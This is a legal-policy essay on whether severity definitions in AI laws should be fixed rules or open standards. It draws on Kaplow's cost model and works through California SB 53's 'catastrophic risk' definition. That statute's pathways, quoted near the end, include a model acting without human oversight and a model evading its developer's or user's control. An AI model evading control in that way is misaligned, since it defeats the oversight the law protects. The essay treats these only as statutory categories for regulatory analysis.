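# Rules versus standards in the legal definition of severe AI harm

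## Rules, standards and the parts of a severity definition

Legal commands can take the form of rules or standards. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anyone acts, so a court or agency mainly has to find the facts afterwards. Whoever applies a standard settles much of its content after the event. Drafters of laws on advanced AI choose between the two whenever a duty, a report or a penalty depends on how bad a harm is. California's SB 53 sets casualty and dollar thresholds for the risks it covers, while the EU AI Act uses a qualitative term, "systemic risk". Both provisions are severity definitions, the parts of a law that set how grave a harm, or a risk of harm, must be before the law's duties apply.

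The usual illustration is a pair of traffic laws from Louis Kaplow's economic analysis, *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). One law bans driving faster than 55 miles per hour, and the other bans driving at an excessive speed. A police officer with a radar gun can resolve most disputes under the first law. Under the second, a judge must also decide what speed was excessive for the road and conditions at the time. Kaplow's later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), distinguishes rules from standards solely by whether the law's content is settled before the conduct (ex ante) or after it (ex post).

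Kaplow also treats the distinction between rules and standards as a matter of degree. It depends on how much guidance people have before they act, whatever the law's wording. A legislature can ban the release of hazardous substances into the water supply and leave courts to decide which substances are hazardous. It can also list them all, or list some and give criteria for the rest. Even the bare ban comes close to a rule if everyone knows that judges will rely on a recent government study of the dangers.

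Most laws contain both rules and standards. A 55 mph speed limit with an exception for emergencies combines a rule about speed with a standard about emergencies. It is therefore more useful to ask which elements of a statute have been settled in advance than to label the whole statute a rule or a standard.

A standard can become a rule after enactment. American towns once banned "excessive or unusual" noise, but officials found those ordinances hard to enforce, according to the Administrative Conference of the United States' *Implementation of the Noise Control Act* (1992). Once portable meters became available, state and local governments began to set limits in decibels. Judges also convert standards into rules. *Standard Textualism*, a review of every divided statutory decision from the US Supreme Court's 2020 to 2022 terms, found that all the justices routinely replaced the legislature's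 standards with rules of their own. However, *Rules Against Rulification* (Coenen 2014) describes several cases in which the Supreme Court barred lower courts from creating subsidiary rules under one of its own standards.

### Timing and detail

Colin Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), imagined a regulator who wants commercial pilots to retire once the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training replacements. He drafted the law in three versions:

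- Nobody may fly a commercial aircraft after turning 60.
- Nobody may fly one who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident.
- Nobody may fly one who falls within a set of tables, which combine experience, hours in the air, age, weight, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements into disqualifying values.

The age limit and the tables are both rules, since a birth date or a medical file decides the case, but the age limit fits on one line and the tables might fill a booklet. The amount of detail in a law is therefore separate from when lawmakers supply it. Kaplow makes the same distinction and adds that standards are often crude in practice. Nobody commissions extensive expert studies for an ordinary negligence case with modest stakes. Tax codes, though written in advance, draw distinctions that a jury given an open question would not draw.

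Writers mean different things by "precision". For Kaplow it means detail. Diver divides it into three qualities. A law is transparent if its words have a well-defined meaning that its audience shares, accessible if people can apply it without much effort, and congruent if its results match the policy behind it. The pilot age limit is transparent but not very congruent, because it grounds healthy pilots of 61 and lets some unfit pilots of 58 fly. "Unreasonable risk" seems to match the policy, but officials will interpret it in different ways. The tables are objective and perhaps accurate, but they take more effort to apply.

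Diver then tried to repair the drafts and mostly failed. An exemption for "reasonably healthy" pilots over 60 brings the vagueness back. An exemption for those who can press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with flying. Adding a list of factors to "unreasonable risk" helps only slightly if the drafter doesn't specify how much weight each factor carries. A drafter who writes "severe harm, taking into account" and then lists considerations has the same problem.

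### Overinclusion and underinclusion

A law is overinclusive when it covers cases outside its purpose, and underinclusive when it misses cases within it. The age-60 limit does both. Kennedy (1976), in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, uses the age of majority as an example. Suppose lawmakers deny legal capacity to the young because immature people lack free will. A cut-off at 21 denies capacity to some people who have free will and grants it to some who don't. Kennedy calls this arbitrariness, and says lawmakers accept it because they expect an official who judges each person's free will directly to do worse.

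Standards also produce errors. Diver notes that officials may misread a vague law and apply it to the wrong people, even if the law fits its purpose on paper. A fair comparison of rules and standards weighs the errors drafters make because they can't foresee every case against the errors officials make when they judge individual cases.

The Federal Aviation Administration adopted the age-60 version in 1959, and it was still in force when Diver wrote. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, examined the rule in guidelines on how specific agency policies should be. The aviation agency knew the rule grounded fit pilots, but it had no test good enough to pick out the unfit ones, and it apparently judged a crash far worse than an early retirement. The rule saved money on hearings and appeals, though constant attacks on it and requests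 for waivers offset part of the saving.

### The case for each form

Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner applied economics to the question in 1974, in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*. They argued that exact laws guide conduct better and make disputes cheaper to resolve, but take more effort to negotiate and fit their purpose less well. Diver loosely based his own list of factors on theirs: the effect on compliance, the errors of over- and underinclusion, and the costs of making and applying the rule.

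From these he expected transparent rules to suit agencies with heavy caseloads and scattered inspectors, and offences that are easy to conceal, such as the unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals. He expected flexible or intricate formulas to suit fields where a misclassified case does great damage. He also expected large legislatures to tend towards open wording, because it leaves their members less to agree on. But Diver called generalizations about the right degree of precision "inherently suspect", because so much depends on who writes, enforces and obeys the particular rule.

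Kennedy traces an older case for rules to the German jurist Rudolph von Ihering. Rules restrain officials who would otherwise decide on improper grounds, from bribes to political bias, and they let people plan. But Kennedy denies that a neutral calculation of costs can settle the choice between rules and standards. He argues that in private law, people who favour strict rules tend to hold individualist views on the substance, while people who favour standards tend to hold altruist ones, so their disagreement over form is partly about what people owe each other. Shiffrin (2010), in *Inducing Moral Deliberation*, disputes the assumption that unclear law is simply worse law. She argues that a standard's lack of clarity can do good by making people deliberate about what they ought to do.

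Schlag (1985), in *Rules and Standards*, doubted that comparing rules with standards yields general conclusions, because each stock argument for rules meets an equally stock argument for standards, and the exchange can continue indefinitely. *Rules, Standards, and Such* (2020) raises a more basic complaint, that legal writers have never agreed on what the distinction measures or where the dividing line falls. Kaplow's definition by timing largely answers that complaint because it uses a single dimension. Schlag's doubt remains, since whether a number works better than an open term still depends on the particular law. This is a reason to examine severity definitions part by part.

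*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2023) lists six requirements for legal definitions and traces each to EU or US law or to good legislative practice. A definition must not be overinclusive, because of the principle that regulation should go no further than its aims require. It must not be underinclusive, or the regulation will be ineffective. It must be precise and understandable, because EU law requires legal certainty and US courts strike down statutes so vague that ordinary people have to guess at their meaning. It should also be practicable, so that people can apply it with little effort and the information they usually have, and flexible enough to remain usable as technology advances.

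Schuett used the list to argue that lawmakers should base the scope of AI regulation on the risks they want to reduce, not on the term "AI". He warns that the list is probably incomplete and covers only two jurisdictions. It also says that a definition "must" meet the first four requirements, but Diver's pilot example shows that a drafter who gains clarity usually loses fit or ease of use, so the requirements are best read as goals to trade against each other. A fixed number of deaths, for example, is precise but may be underinclusive, while "significant harm" is roughly the reverse.

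### Five parts of a severity definition

The same analysis applies to the parts of a single definition. The five-part division below applies these ideas, but none of the authors named so far proposed it. An invented statute might impose duties on a developer if its model has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance in any year of substantially contributing to the deaths of 20 or more people by disabling a water or power supply, excluding deaths in a lawful military operation. A drafter could have written each part of this statute as either a rule or a standard.

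| Part | What it fixes | Written as a rule | Written as a standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | How much harm counts | 20 or more deaths | Grave loss of life |
| Probability | How likely the harm must be | At least one in a thousand per year | A material risk |
| Causation | How the model and the harm must be connected | The model itself sent the command that cut the supply | The model substantially contributed |
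| Pathway | The route by which the harm comes about | Disabling a water or power supply | Disrupting essential services |
| Exclusions | Which harms do not count | Deaths of soldiers on active duty | Deaths the developer could not reasonably have prevented |

In the invented statute, magnitude, probability and pathway come from the rule column, and causation comes from the standard column. The exclusion falls somewhere between, because "military operation" is fairly clear but the meaning of "lawful" can be disputed at length.

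The duties apply only if every part of the definition is met. A single fixed element can therefore make a developer certain that it is outside the law, but it can be certain that it is inside only if every contested element is clear. Suppose a power cut kills 25 people, and the attacker had used the model to write some of the code. The death toll is undisputed, but the outcome depends on how a court reads "substantially contribute", so the numerical threshold does not make it easier to predict. If the power cut kills three people, too few have died to meet the definition, however the court would have read the causal phrase.

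A numerical threshold can also work more like a standard than a rule. The one-in-a-thousand threshold is exact, but without an agreed method, two competent teams could study the same model and produce estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred. By Kaplow's test of how much guidance people have in advance, that element is close to a standard until a regulator publishes a method. Counting deaths is easier, but the invented statute does not specify how soon after the power cut a death must occur, or whether two cuts a week apart are one event.

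### Three jobs for one definition

Severity definitions also differ in their legal effects. One may trigger a duty to assess risks before a model's release, another may trigger a duty to report an incident, and another may be the basis for a penalty. Different parts of the definition matter most for each of these purposes.

A risk assessment is made before any harm has happened, so it depends mostly on probability, and magnitude and causation have to be forecast. The closest parallel in Diver's article is licensing, where officials also have to predict. Diver expects lawmakers to use more open terms there, since simple rules are bad at predicting complicated things. The analogy is imperfect because he was writing about criteria read by officials, and here the developer's own staff may have to apply the test.

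An incident report comes after the event, so its legal trigger need not include probability unless the law also covers near misses. Causation is harder to establish, because engineers may know within hours that a water plant has failed but need months to work out whether and how a model contributed. A report is also easy to withhold, and concealment is one of the conditions under which Diver favours transparent rules. Both problems suggest using a trigger that staff can check on the first day, such as the failure of a named kind of facility while a model had access to its controls.

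Penalizing a developer requires deciding whether it is liable and how much it pays. Diver observed that lawmakers tend to define offences precisely and leave punishments open. Everyone subject to the law has to read the definition of the offence, while only a few officials set sanctions, in far fewer cases and with several aims to balance. American law on hazardous cargo followed this pattern when the Administrative Conference examined it. Long, detailed regulations specified exactly how to comply, while agency lawyers had wide discretion over civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Conference defended this discretion because the regulations were bound to be overinclusive, and it let the lawyers fit the sanction to the offence and the offender.

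A legislature that uses one definition for all three purposes has less to draft, but the definition may fit at least one of them poorly. A threshold of twenty deaths might be sensible for the heaviest penalties. If the same threshold triggered incident reports, a regulator would not be entitled to a report until twenty people had died.

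## Kaplow's cost model applied to AI severity definitions

Kaplow's 1992 article compares the costs of rules and standards at three stages. At enactment, lawmakers decide what the law requires and write it down. Next, people considering an act decide whether to pay for legal advice, and then whether to go ahead and how carefully. At adjudication, a court or agency applies the law to an act that caused harm. Kaplow argues that rules typically cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more to interpret and apply.

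Suppose a legislature wants a severity definition to cover disasters with 20 or more deaths. It has to hold hearings, commission risk studies and bargain to settle on that number. It could avoid most of that work by writing "grave loss of life". Each developer would then need lawyers to predict what a court would consider grave, and the parties would argue that question at trial after a disaster.

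The appendix to the article turns this into algebra, using differences in cost between the two forms:

- k is the extra promulgation cost of a rule.
- c is the extra advice cost of a standard, for each actor who takes advice.
- e is the extra adjudication cost of a standard, for each case.
- n is the number of actors.
- p is the probability that an actor causes harm, which leads to a case.

Expenses that are the same under a rule and a standard cancel out. Under either one, a developer has to forecast what its model might do, so c covers only the extra work of predicting where a court would draw the line.

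### Who takes advice

The comparison depends on whether people learn the law before they act. Suppose first that nobody does, and everyone acts on a rough idea of it. Then c does not affect the comparison. The legislature pays k once, and the rule saves e in every case that reaches a court. With n actors and a probability of harm p, the expected number of cases is np and the expected saving is npe. The rule costs more than the standard if k > npe.

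Now suppose everyone takes advice under either form. A rule then also saves c per actor, or nc in total, and it costs more than the standard only if k > nc + npe. The value of p may be lower than before, because informed people take better precautions, but it is the same under both forms because everyone has learned the same law.

People might also take advice under a rule but go without it under a standard. Posner (1997), in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, considers this plausible because a lawyer can look up a rule in the statute but has to study a body of case law to predict how a court will apply a standard. The rule then increases spending on advice, but it also improves behaviour. Kaplow expects fewer people to abandon harmless plans out of fear of the law, and fewer to go ahead with harmful ones because they think a penalty is unlikely. To compare the two forms, lawmakers have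 to take the value of the better behaviour, subtract what people spend on advice and precautions, and recalculate the adjudication costs with the new accident rate. The rule is worth having if the total exceeds k.

Posner points out that some people will never learn the law in either form, some will learn it only if it is a rule, and some will learn it either way, so the result depends on the size of each group. A large AI developer would probably buy legal advice under either form, because advice costs little compared with training a model. A small company that adapts someone else's model might check a number in a statute but never ask a lawyer what "grave" means.

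Legal advice is also worth getting only if it could change a decision. In Kaplow's analysis, people who stand to gain little from an act may drop it if the law is costly to learn, and people who stand to gain a great deal may go ahead regardless. Those in between are the most likely to seek advice. A developer that expects a model to earn billions may therefore release it whatever its lawyers say about the meaning of "grave", although it would still want to know whether it has to file a report.

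### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Developers covered by a statute carry out 60 model assessments a year, in which they decide whether a model's risks meet the severity definition. A standard adds $50,000 (c) in advice costs to each assessment. Each assessed model has a one-in-a-thousand chance (p) of causing a catastrophe that leads to litigation. Litigating under a standard costs $2 million (e) more than under a rule, and drafting a rule costs $5 million (k) more than drafting a standard. The variable n counts assessments rather than developers, assuming a developer needs fresh advice for each model.

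If every developer takes advice, a rule saves 60 × $50,000 = $3 million a year on advice and 60 × 0.001 × $2 million = $120,000 a year on adjudication. The total is $3.12 million a year, so the rule recovers its $5 million drafting cost if it stays right for about 1.6 years. The adjudication savings alone would take about 42 years to cover that cost.

The 42-year payback estimate is too low because it treats a dollar saved in four decades as equal to a dollar spent today. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, saving $120,000 a year forever is worth $2.4 million now, so adjudication savings alone would never repay the $5 million. With the savings on advice included, the same discount rate lengthens the payback period only to about 1.7 years.

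Changing one figure at a time shows which ones matter:

| Change to the example | Yearly saving from a rule | Years to recover the drafting cost |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $3.12 million | 1.6 |
| Probability of harm is 1 in 10,000 | $3.01 million | 1.7 |
| Probability of harm is 1 in 100 | $4.20 million | 1.2 |
| Extra advice costs $5,000 per assessment | $0.42 million | 11.9 |
| 6 assessments a year | $0.31 million | 16.0 |
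| Extra drafting cost is $20 million | $3.12 million | 6.4 |

Experts would dispute the probability of a catastrophe more than any other figure, but it has the least effect on the choice between a rule and a standard. The number of assessments and the cost of advice affect that choice far more.

Kaplow concludes that rules tend to do better when an activity is frequent, and standards when behaviour varies so much that any particular scenario is rare. He contrasts dry-cleaning and automotive fluids with substances that hardly anyone uses. Many small businesses throw out the common fluids and can't easily study the effects, so it is worth specifying permitted disposal methods in advance. Most of the situations that a rule for the rare substances would cover may never arise.

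Kaplow warns against judging frequency by the number of court cases. An activity can be common while cases are few, because harm is improbable, nobody detects it, or the parties settle. The rarity of AI catastrophes is therefore not enough reason to choose a standard. In the example, catastrophes are rare, but developers have to apply the definition 60 times a year, and nearly all the savings come from those 60 occasions.

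Developers may not need fresh advice each time, though, because one legal opinion on what "grave loss of life" means could serve for many models. If the 60 assessments come from ten developers, and each buys one opinion for $50,000 and keeps using it, the rule would save $500,000 on advice once, plus $120,000 a year on adjudication, and would take over 37 years to pay for itself. So the case for a rule is strong only if the open term raises new legal questions with each model. That is more likely for a phrase like "materially contributes", whose application depends on what each model can do, than for a phrase about the number of deaths.

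Some parts of a severity definition are also applied more often than others. Every assessment involves magnitude, because every developer has to know how much harm counts as severe. A particular pathway, such as using a model to tamper with a dam or corrupt a blood bank's records, may come up once in a decade or never. By Kaplow's reasoning, a legislature with limited drafting resources should specify magnitude first, and then only the pathways that developers are likely to encounter repeatedly.

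So far the example has assumed that a rule changes no one's behaviour. Suppose instead that developers take advice only under the rule, at $20,000 per assessment, and as a result spend $2 million a year on extra precautions. If these precautions lower the probability of catastrophe from 0.001 to 0.0009, and a catastrophe costs society $1 billion, expected harm falls by 60 × 0.0001 × $1 billion = $6 million a year. Subtracting $1.2 million for advice and $2 million for precautions leaves a gain of $2.8 million a year, before any saving on adjudication. Lowering the probability of catastrophe by 0.0001 is thus worth about twice as much as all the legal costs saved in the original example.

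### Waiting for a precedent

A legislature might enact a standard and let the courts turn it into a rule through precedent. Kaplow asks why this should be better than announcing the rule at the start. The court still has to formulate the rule when it decides a case, and until then everyone goes without the cheaper legal advice and better guidance that a rule provides.

The delay is especially long when harm is improbable. If the probability is one in a thousand, developers can expect to complete about 1,000 assessments before the first case, which would take nearly 17 years at 60 a year. The chance of a case is roughly 26 per cent within five years and 45 per cent within ten. Over 1,000 assessments, developers would spend an extra $50 million on advice, ten times what it would have cost to draft the rule.

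The first case might also resolve little. The parties may settle before judgment, which would leave no precedent. Even if a court holds that 25 deaths were "grave loss of life", a developer whose model might cause eight deaths still doesn't know whether eight would qualify.

One advantage of delay is that lawmakers can learn something in the meantime. Kaplow accepts this but thinks the benefit is often small. Many courts announce precedents with hardly more information than they had when the question first arose, and a single case supplies only one data point. A government that wants information can usually get it faster by commissioning a study. It can also announce a rule now and revise it later, as legislatures do with tax codes. In the invented example, even a legislature that had to spend the full $5 million again every two years, because models had changed, would save slightly more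 than it spent, since two years of savings are worth $6.24 million.

These figures assume that a case can arise only after a catastrophe. Many laws also let an agency act against a developer that failed to assess a risk or file a report, even if no one was hurt. If an agency challenged one assessment in twenty, there would be three disputes a year, and the first ruling might arrive within months. Kaplow also notes that less authoritative interpretations, such as an enforcement agency's public statements, guide behaviour to some degree. He mentions anticipatory adjudication as well, in which a party asks for a legal decision before it acts. A legislature that chooses an open severity term could therefore avoid most of the delay by giving an agency the power and budget to interpret the term early, though the agency would then bear much of the cost that the legislature had avoided.

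### Simple laws and detailed laws

The most common objection to a numerical severity threshold is that it will be over- and underinclusive. Kaplow traces this problem to simplicity, not to timing. People who make the objection usually compare a simple rule with a detailed standard. The rule loses because it makes fewer distinctions, and it would lose to a detailed rule for the same reason. A fair comparison holds the amount of detail constant:

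| | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 20 or more deaths | "Grave harm", where judges look mainly at the death toll |
| Detailed | A schedule that assigns points for deaths, injuries and days without water or power, and sets a total | "Grave harm", where judges hear evidence on deaths, injuries, displacement and lost services |

Suppose an attacker uses a model to shut down a city's water supply for three weeks. Nobody dies, but two million people have to leave or queue for bottled water. This does not count as severe harm under the simple rule, and a judge who applies the simple standard and thinks mainly about deaths may also exclude it. The detailed rule and the detailed standard can both cover it.

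Whether the law is a rule or a standard, detail adds to the cost of formulating, learning and applying it. Kaplow argues that detail tends to be worthwhile where formulation and adjudication cost little relative to the activity, provided that people can learn the law without prohibitive expense. His example is a complicated set of rules on the routes that trucks may use to carry hazardous substances. Most drivers will ignore the rules because they never carry such substances. The drivers whose behaviour matters are the few who carry them regularly, and they will learn the routes.

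Frontier developers resemble those few drivers. They have legal staff, they will apply the definition repeatedly, and the general public never has to read it. A fairly long schedule of harms would therefore burden them less than it would thousands of small firms. Kaplow adds that high total spending on compliance may mean that many people face decisions in which the details matter, so it doesn't prove that a law is too complex. However, the drafting cost is also spread over fewer developers, so the argument supports a detailed schedule only if they use it often.

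However, Kaplow notes that when people have to report on themselves, as developers do under an incident-reporting law, a more detailed law may lead some of them to gather information only to decide how to report what they did, without changing what they do. A developer could spend heavily on deciding whether an incident scored 98 or 102 points on the schedule and learn nothing that would prevent the next one.

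Kaplow's argument doesn't remove the problem of unforeseen harm. A drafter can include only the distinctions that come to mind, whereas a judge sees the actual event. Even a detailed schedule will miss a long failure of the banking system if no one thought to assign points for it. Deciding afterwards has a real advantage here, but the advantage comes from better information and applies mainly to the parts of a definition where surprises are likely. It matters less for a death threshold, which a drafter can set without foreseeing new causes of death.

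### The same content before and after

The formulas compare a rule with an equivalent standard, so they assume that lawmakers beforehand and judges afterwards would settle on the same content. That assumption isolates the effect of timing on costs. It is doubtful for severity definitions, since legislators may choose a threshold of 20 deaths because both parties could accept it, while a court with evidence about the harm might have set it at ten.

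If the rule in the invented example lasts five years, it saves $15.6 million in legal costs. Drafting it costs $5 million, so the net saving is $10.6 million, or about $35,000 for each of the 300 assessments. At a social cost of $1 billion per catastrophe, that saving disappears if the rule's worse content raises the probability of catastrophe per assessment by 3.5 in 100,000, from 0.001 to about 0.001035. A threshold set too high could easily cause an increase that large if it led developers to skip precautions against disasters with 10 to 19 deaths.

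Standards can lead to the same kind of error. A court might eventually hold that ten deaths are "grave", but the ruling protects people only if developers predicted it when they chose their precautions. Kaplow argues more generally that details settled only at adjudication influence behaviour only so far as people can foresee them. The right comparison is therefore between the number in the rule and the numbers developers would guess under the standard. Developers with a commercial reason to guess high might well assume that "grave" means more than 20 deaths.

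### What advice is worth to a developer

The model also lets private actors decide whether to buy advice. That works well if the advice is worth as much to them as to society. Kaplow finds that the two values match in a simple setting, where an actor pays for all the harm it causes and courts make no predictable errors. They can differ if courts make mistakes, people misjudge the value of information, the law imposes liability only for negligence, or information helps people get around the law.

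They also diverge when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) raises this problem for banks, whose failure could damage the whole economy. Suing a bank after a massive loss would achieve little, because it would have no money left. Suppose that a developer with $2 billion in assets releases a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $20 billion in harm. The expected harm is $20 million, but the developer's expected liability is at most $2 million. Spending $3 million on advice and precautions that halve the risk would reduce expected harm by $10 million but the developer's expected liability by at most $1 million, so the developer has no financial reason to spend the money.

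A rule can lower the price of legal advice, but this developer might ignore even free advice if the only sanction came after a catastrophe. It needs a reason to act beforehand, such as a fine for failing to assess its model. The fine would have to be small enough for the developer to pay and likely enough to affect its decisions. The severity definition then determines when the fine applies, and a clear definition makes the fine easier to impose. This is a stronger reason to fix the definition in advance than the savings on legal advice.

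A numerical threshold is harder to justify if it helps developers avoid the law. Kaplow observes that specifying the law in advance can be a mistake where evasion is the main concern, as in tax, because people can more easily arrange their affairs around it. A developer that knows the threshold is 20 deaths has an incentive to forecast 19. Regulators could limit this by also specifying the forecasting method, but that would add to the cost of drafting the rule.

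### Costs that only the developer knows

Kotowski and colleagues question a different assumption, that everyone knows what compliance costs. A firm often knows what a precaution would cost it when the regulator doesn't. A regulator setting a rule has to decide from public information, but under a standard it can first watch what firms do, infer their costs, and then say what the law requires.

In the model, each firm can take a precaution or not. The precaution benefits society by more than it costs a low-cost firm, but by less than it costs a high-cost firm. The regulator wants only low-cost firms to take it, but has to impose the same requirement on every firm. No firm volunteers, because the benefit goes to others.

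Suppose that an extra safeguard is worth $10 million to society and costs a developer either $4 million or $14 million. Requiring it yields a net gain of $6 million if the developer's cost is low and a net loss of $4 million if it is high. A regulator that writes a rule should therefore require the safeguard if it thinks the chance that developers are low-cost exceeds 40 per cent. A regulator that uses a standard can look at what developers have done before it decides.

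Developers may act differently because they can anticipate how the regulator will respond. Suppose a single low-cost developer leaves out a $4 million safeguard, and adding it after training costs an extra $7 million. The $11 million total would exceed the safeguard's benefit, so a regulator that weighs costs and benefits won't require it. The developer can foresee this and avoid the $4 million expense. If adding the safeguard late cost only an extra $2 million, the $6 million total would still be below the benefit, and the regulator's threat to require it would be credible. Kotowski and colleagues conclude that when adjustment costs are high and there is one powerful firm, the regulator may do better to commit to a rule first.

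With many small firms, no single firm can influence the standard much, and the regulator can often learn enough from their behaviour to justify the expense of making some of them adjust. Greater uncertainty about costs also favours a standard, because the regulator has more to learn.

These findings concern the level of care, but they also apply to a regulator that waits to define "serious harm" until it has seen how developers classify their own models. Only a few companies train the most advanced models. If each classifies its models as safely below the threshold, the regulator may take this as evidence that a lower threshold would be very expensive, when the companies were only anticipating its reaction. Retraining a model is also costly, which makes a late decision harder to enforce. But regulators know little about what safeguards cost, and Kotowski and colleagues find that a standard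 can often yield valuable information despite strategic behaviour. Having so few developers probably makes a rule the better choice, but Kotowski and colleagues' model deliberately leaves out the costs of acquiring information that are central to Kaplow's, so neither model is enough to settle the question alone.

### Probable harm and overcompliance

Posner restates Kaplow's model for a legislature that knows only the probability that an action will cause harm. He then objects that the legislature would also need to know, among other things, the price of advice, the cost of enforcement, and the accident rates among people who know the law and among those who don't. For AI catastrophes, even the probability of harm is unknown.

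He extends the objection to the estimates themselves. Making them costs money, so a legislature that wants to economize should first work out whether they are worth making, then whether that inquiry is worth making, and so on without end. If it instead holds hearings thorough enough to produce every relevant number, it will have learned what the law should say and might as well enact a rule. He adds that real legislatures don't make such calculations and mostly copy earlier laws. A state that copies another state's severity definition, for instance, avoids most of the drafting cost without any analysis.

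The objection is weaker for severity definitions than for law in general. In the invented example, raising the probability of catastrophe from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred changes the payback period by only about half a year, so a legislature can compare a rule with a standard without knowing that probability well. It needs a rough idea of how many assessments developers will carry out and what they will spend on lawyers, which it could get by asking them. But it could not use their answers to decide whether the threshold should be 10 deaths or 50. A legislature can therefore know enough to prefer a rule before it has done most of the work of writing one.

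Posner also gives a reason to avoid standards even when the regulated conduct is rare. People who can't tell what a standard requires will try to display the qualities they think a court will look for. His example is the Soviet Union, where motorcycle helmets at first came only from Western Europe. The government never banned them, but it ran a press campaign against people who wore them, and by the early 1960s riders wore them only at night. He expects the effect to be smaller in the United States because courts lack a police state's powers. He calls these points speculative.

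Kaplow reaches a similar result with a different argument. Under a negligence rule, taking slightly more care can free someone from a very large liability, so people who are unsure how much care the law requires may take too much. The usual example is doctors who order unnecessary tests for fear of malpractice suits. Great uncertainty can instead lead people to take too little care.

A developer facing a duty to report "serious" incidents might similarly report every malfunction, or publish long safety documents that would look good in court. Posner accepts that overcompliance can be worth its cost if it reduces harm enough, and extra testing may well do that when the risks are catastrophic. Large numbers of trivial reports are harder to defend, because the regulator's staff have to read them all to find the few that matter.

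## California's SB 53: fixed numbers joined to open terms

SB 53 puts fixed numbers and open terms into the same sentence. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it became Chapter 138 of that year's statutes, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Its severity definition is called "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Act in an online archive of AI laws, gives the wording. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm. More than 50 people must die or suffer serious injury, or property damage must exceed $1 billion. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

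- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Whether the Act covers a company depends on the computing power used in training and, for the heavier duties, on annual revenue above $500 million. The definition of catastrophic risk doesn't affect coverage, so a large developer has to publish a safety framework even if none of its models poses such a risk. The definition determines what the framework must address. It also affects which dangers employees can report under the Act's whistleblower protections, which statements about risk can be unlawfully misleading, and which incidents developers must report.

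### Rules and standards within the definition

The labels in this table apply Kaplow's test of how much people can know in advance. Neither he nor the legislature assigned them.

| Element | Wording of the Act | Form | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties | Death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people | Rule | How bad a "serious" injury is |
| Property | More than $1 billion in damage or loss | Rule | How to value intangible property |
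| Grouping | "A single incident" | In between | When linked events count as one |
| Probability | "Foreseeable and material risk" | Standard | How likely the harm must be |
| Causation | "Materially contribute" | Standard | How large the developer's part must be |
| Weapons | "Expert-level assistance" with listed weapons | Rule for the weapons, standard for the help | Which expert, and how much help |
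| Autonomous conduct | "No meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Rule for the list of crimes, standard for the oversight | How closely a person must supervise |
| Loss of control | "Evading the control" of the developer or user | Standard | Whether a brief or partial failure counts |
| Exclusions | Loss of equity value, lawful federal activity, information already public in "substantially similar form" | Mostly rule for the first two, standard for the third | How similar the public version must be |

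Some elements marked as rules are less settled than they look. Courts have long experience with murder and theft, for example, but both crimes depend partly on the offender's state of mind, and the Act doesn't specify how to apply that requirement to a model. A judge could look only at what the model did or require something comparable to intent. That choice would determine whether an accidental killing by an unsupervised system counts.

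The exclusion for public information raises a similar problem. Suppose a model assembles a previously unpublished weapon protocol from facts in 30 published papers. A court would have to decide whether the scattered papers are "substantially similar" to the protocol. Courts must also construe the Act liberally to carry out its purposes. A judge could rely on that requirement to read "materially contribute" broadly, but could hardly use it to lower the threshold of more than 50 casualties.

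Even specialists can misread this definition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an explainer from a policy research group, puts the threshold at "50 or more" people, while the Act sets it at more than 50. It also lists the three pathways as separate kinds of catastrophic risk, alongside the casualty and dollar figures. The Act requires both a pathway and the scale of harm. Under the explainer's reading, a model that gave expert help with a chemical weapon would qualify even if the weapon could hurt only five people.

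### Testing the edges

An incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people to meet the definition's casualty threshold. Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough. Property damage has a separate threshold of more than $1 billion, so an attack that seriously injured 50 people and destroyed exactly $1 billion of property would meet neither.

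The phrase "a single incident" is harder to apply. Suppose an unsupervised model defrauds 200,000 people of $6,000 each over four months, for a total of $1.2 billion. The statute lists theft by false pretence. A prosecutor could call the whole operation one incident because one model ran it with one method. The developer could reply that there were 200,000 incidents, each far below the threshold.

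The bill's history favours the developer. In July 2025 the draft covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final text has only "single incident". A court that consulted the earlier draft might well conclude that lawmakers meant to exclude long-running schemes.

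The Act also leaves unclear which economic losses count as loss of property. It defines property as tangible or intangible, so destroyed data probably counts. But suppose an attack by a model shuts down card payments for a week, and shops lose $3 billion in sales without losing any goods, money or records. Those lost sales are not obviously a loss of property. The Act expressly excludes only falls in the value of equity. The state could argue that lawmakers would have listed lost sales too if they had wanted to exclude them, while the developer could answer that lost sales were never property, so nobody needed to exclude them.

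A disaster can also fall outside the definition because a human directed the attack, however many people die. The July draft included models that "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", but the final text requires the model to carry out the attack itself, without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step while it disables hospital systems, and 500 patients die, the cyberattack pathway probably doesn't apply because the gang supervised the model closely. That amendment may exclude more deaths than any plausible change to the 50-person threshold.

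### From 100 people to 50

The July draft set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people and the property threshold at $1 billion. The committee explained these figures by saying that a high threshold would capture "only the most dire situations". That is a reason for choosing a high number, but not for choosing 100 over 80 or 200.

By September the casualty figure had fallen from 100 to 50, while the dollar figure stayed the same. The Assembly Committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), gave no reason for the change. It listed how lawmakers had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, such as by raising the revenue threshold and reducing the maximum penalty. The list omits the lower casualty threshold, which widened the bill.

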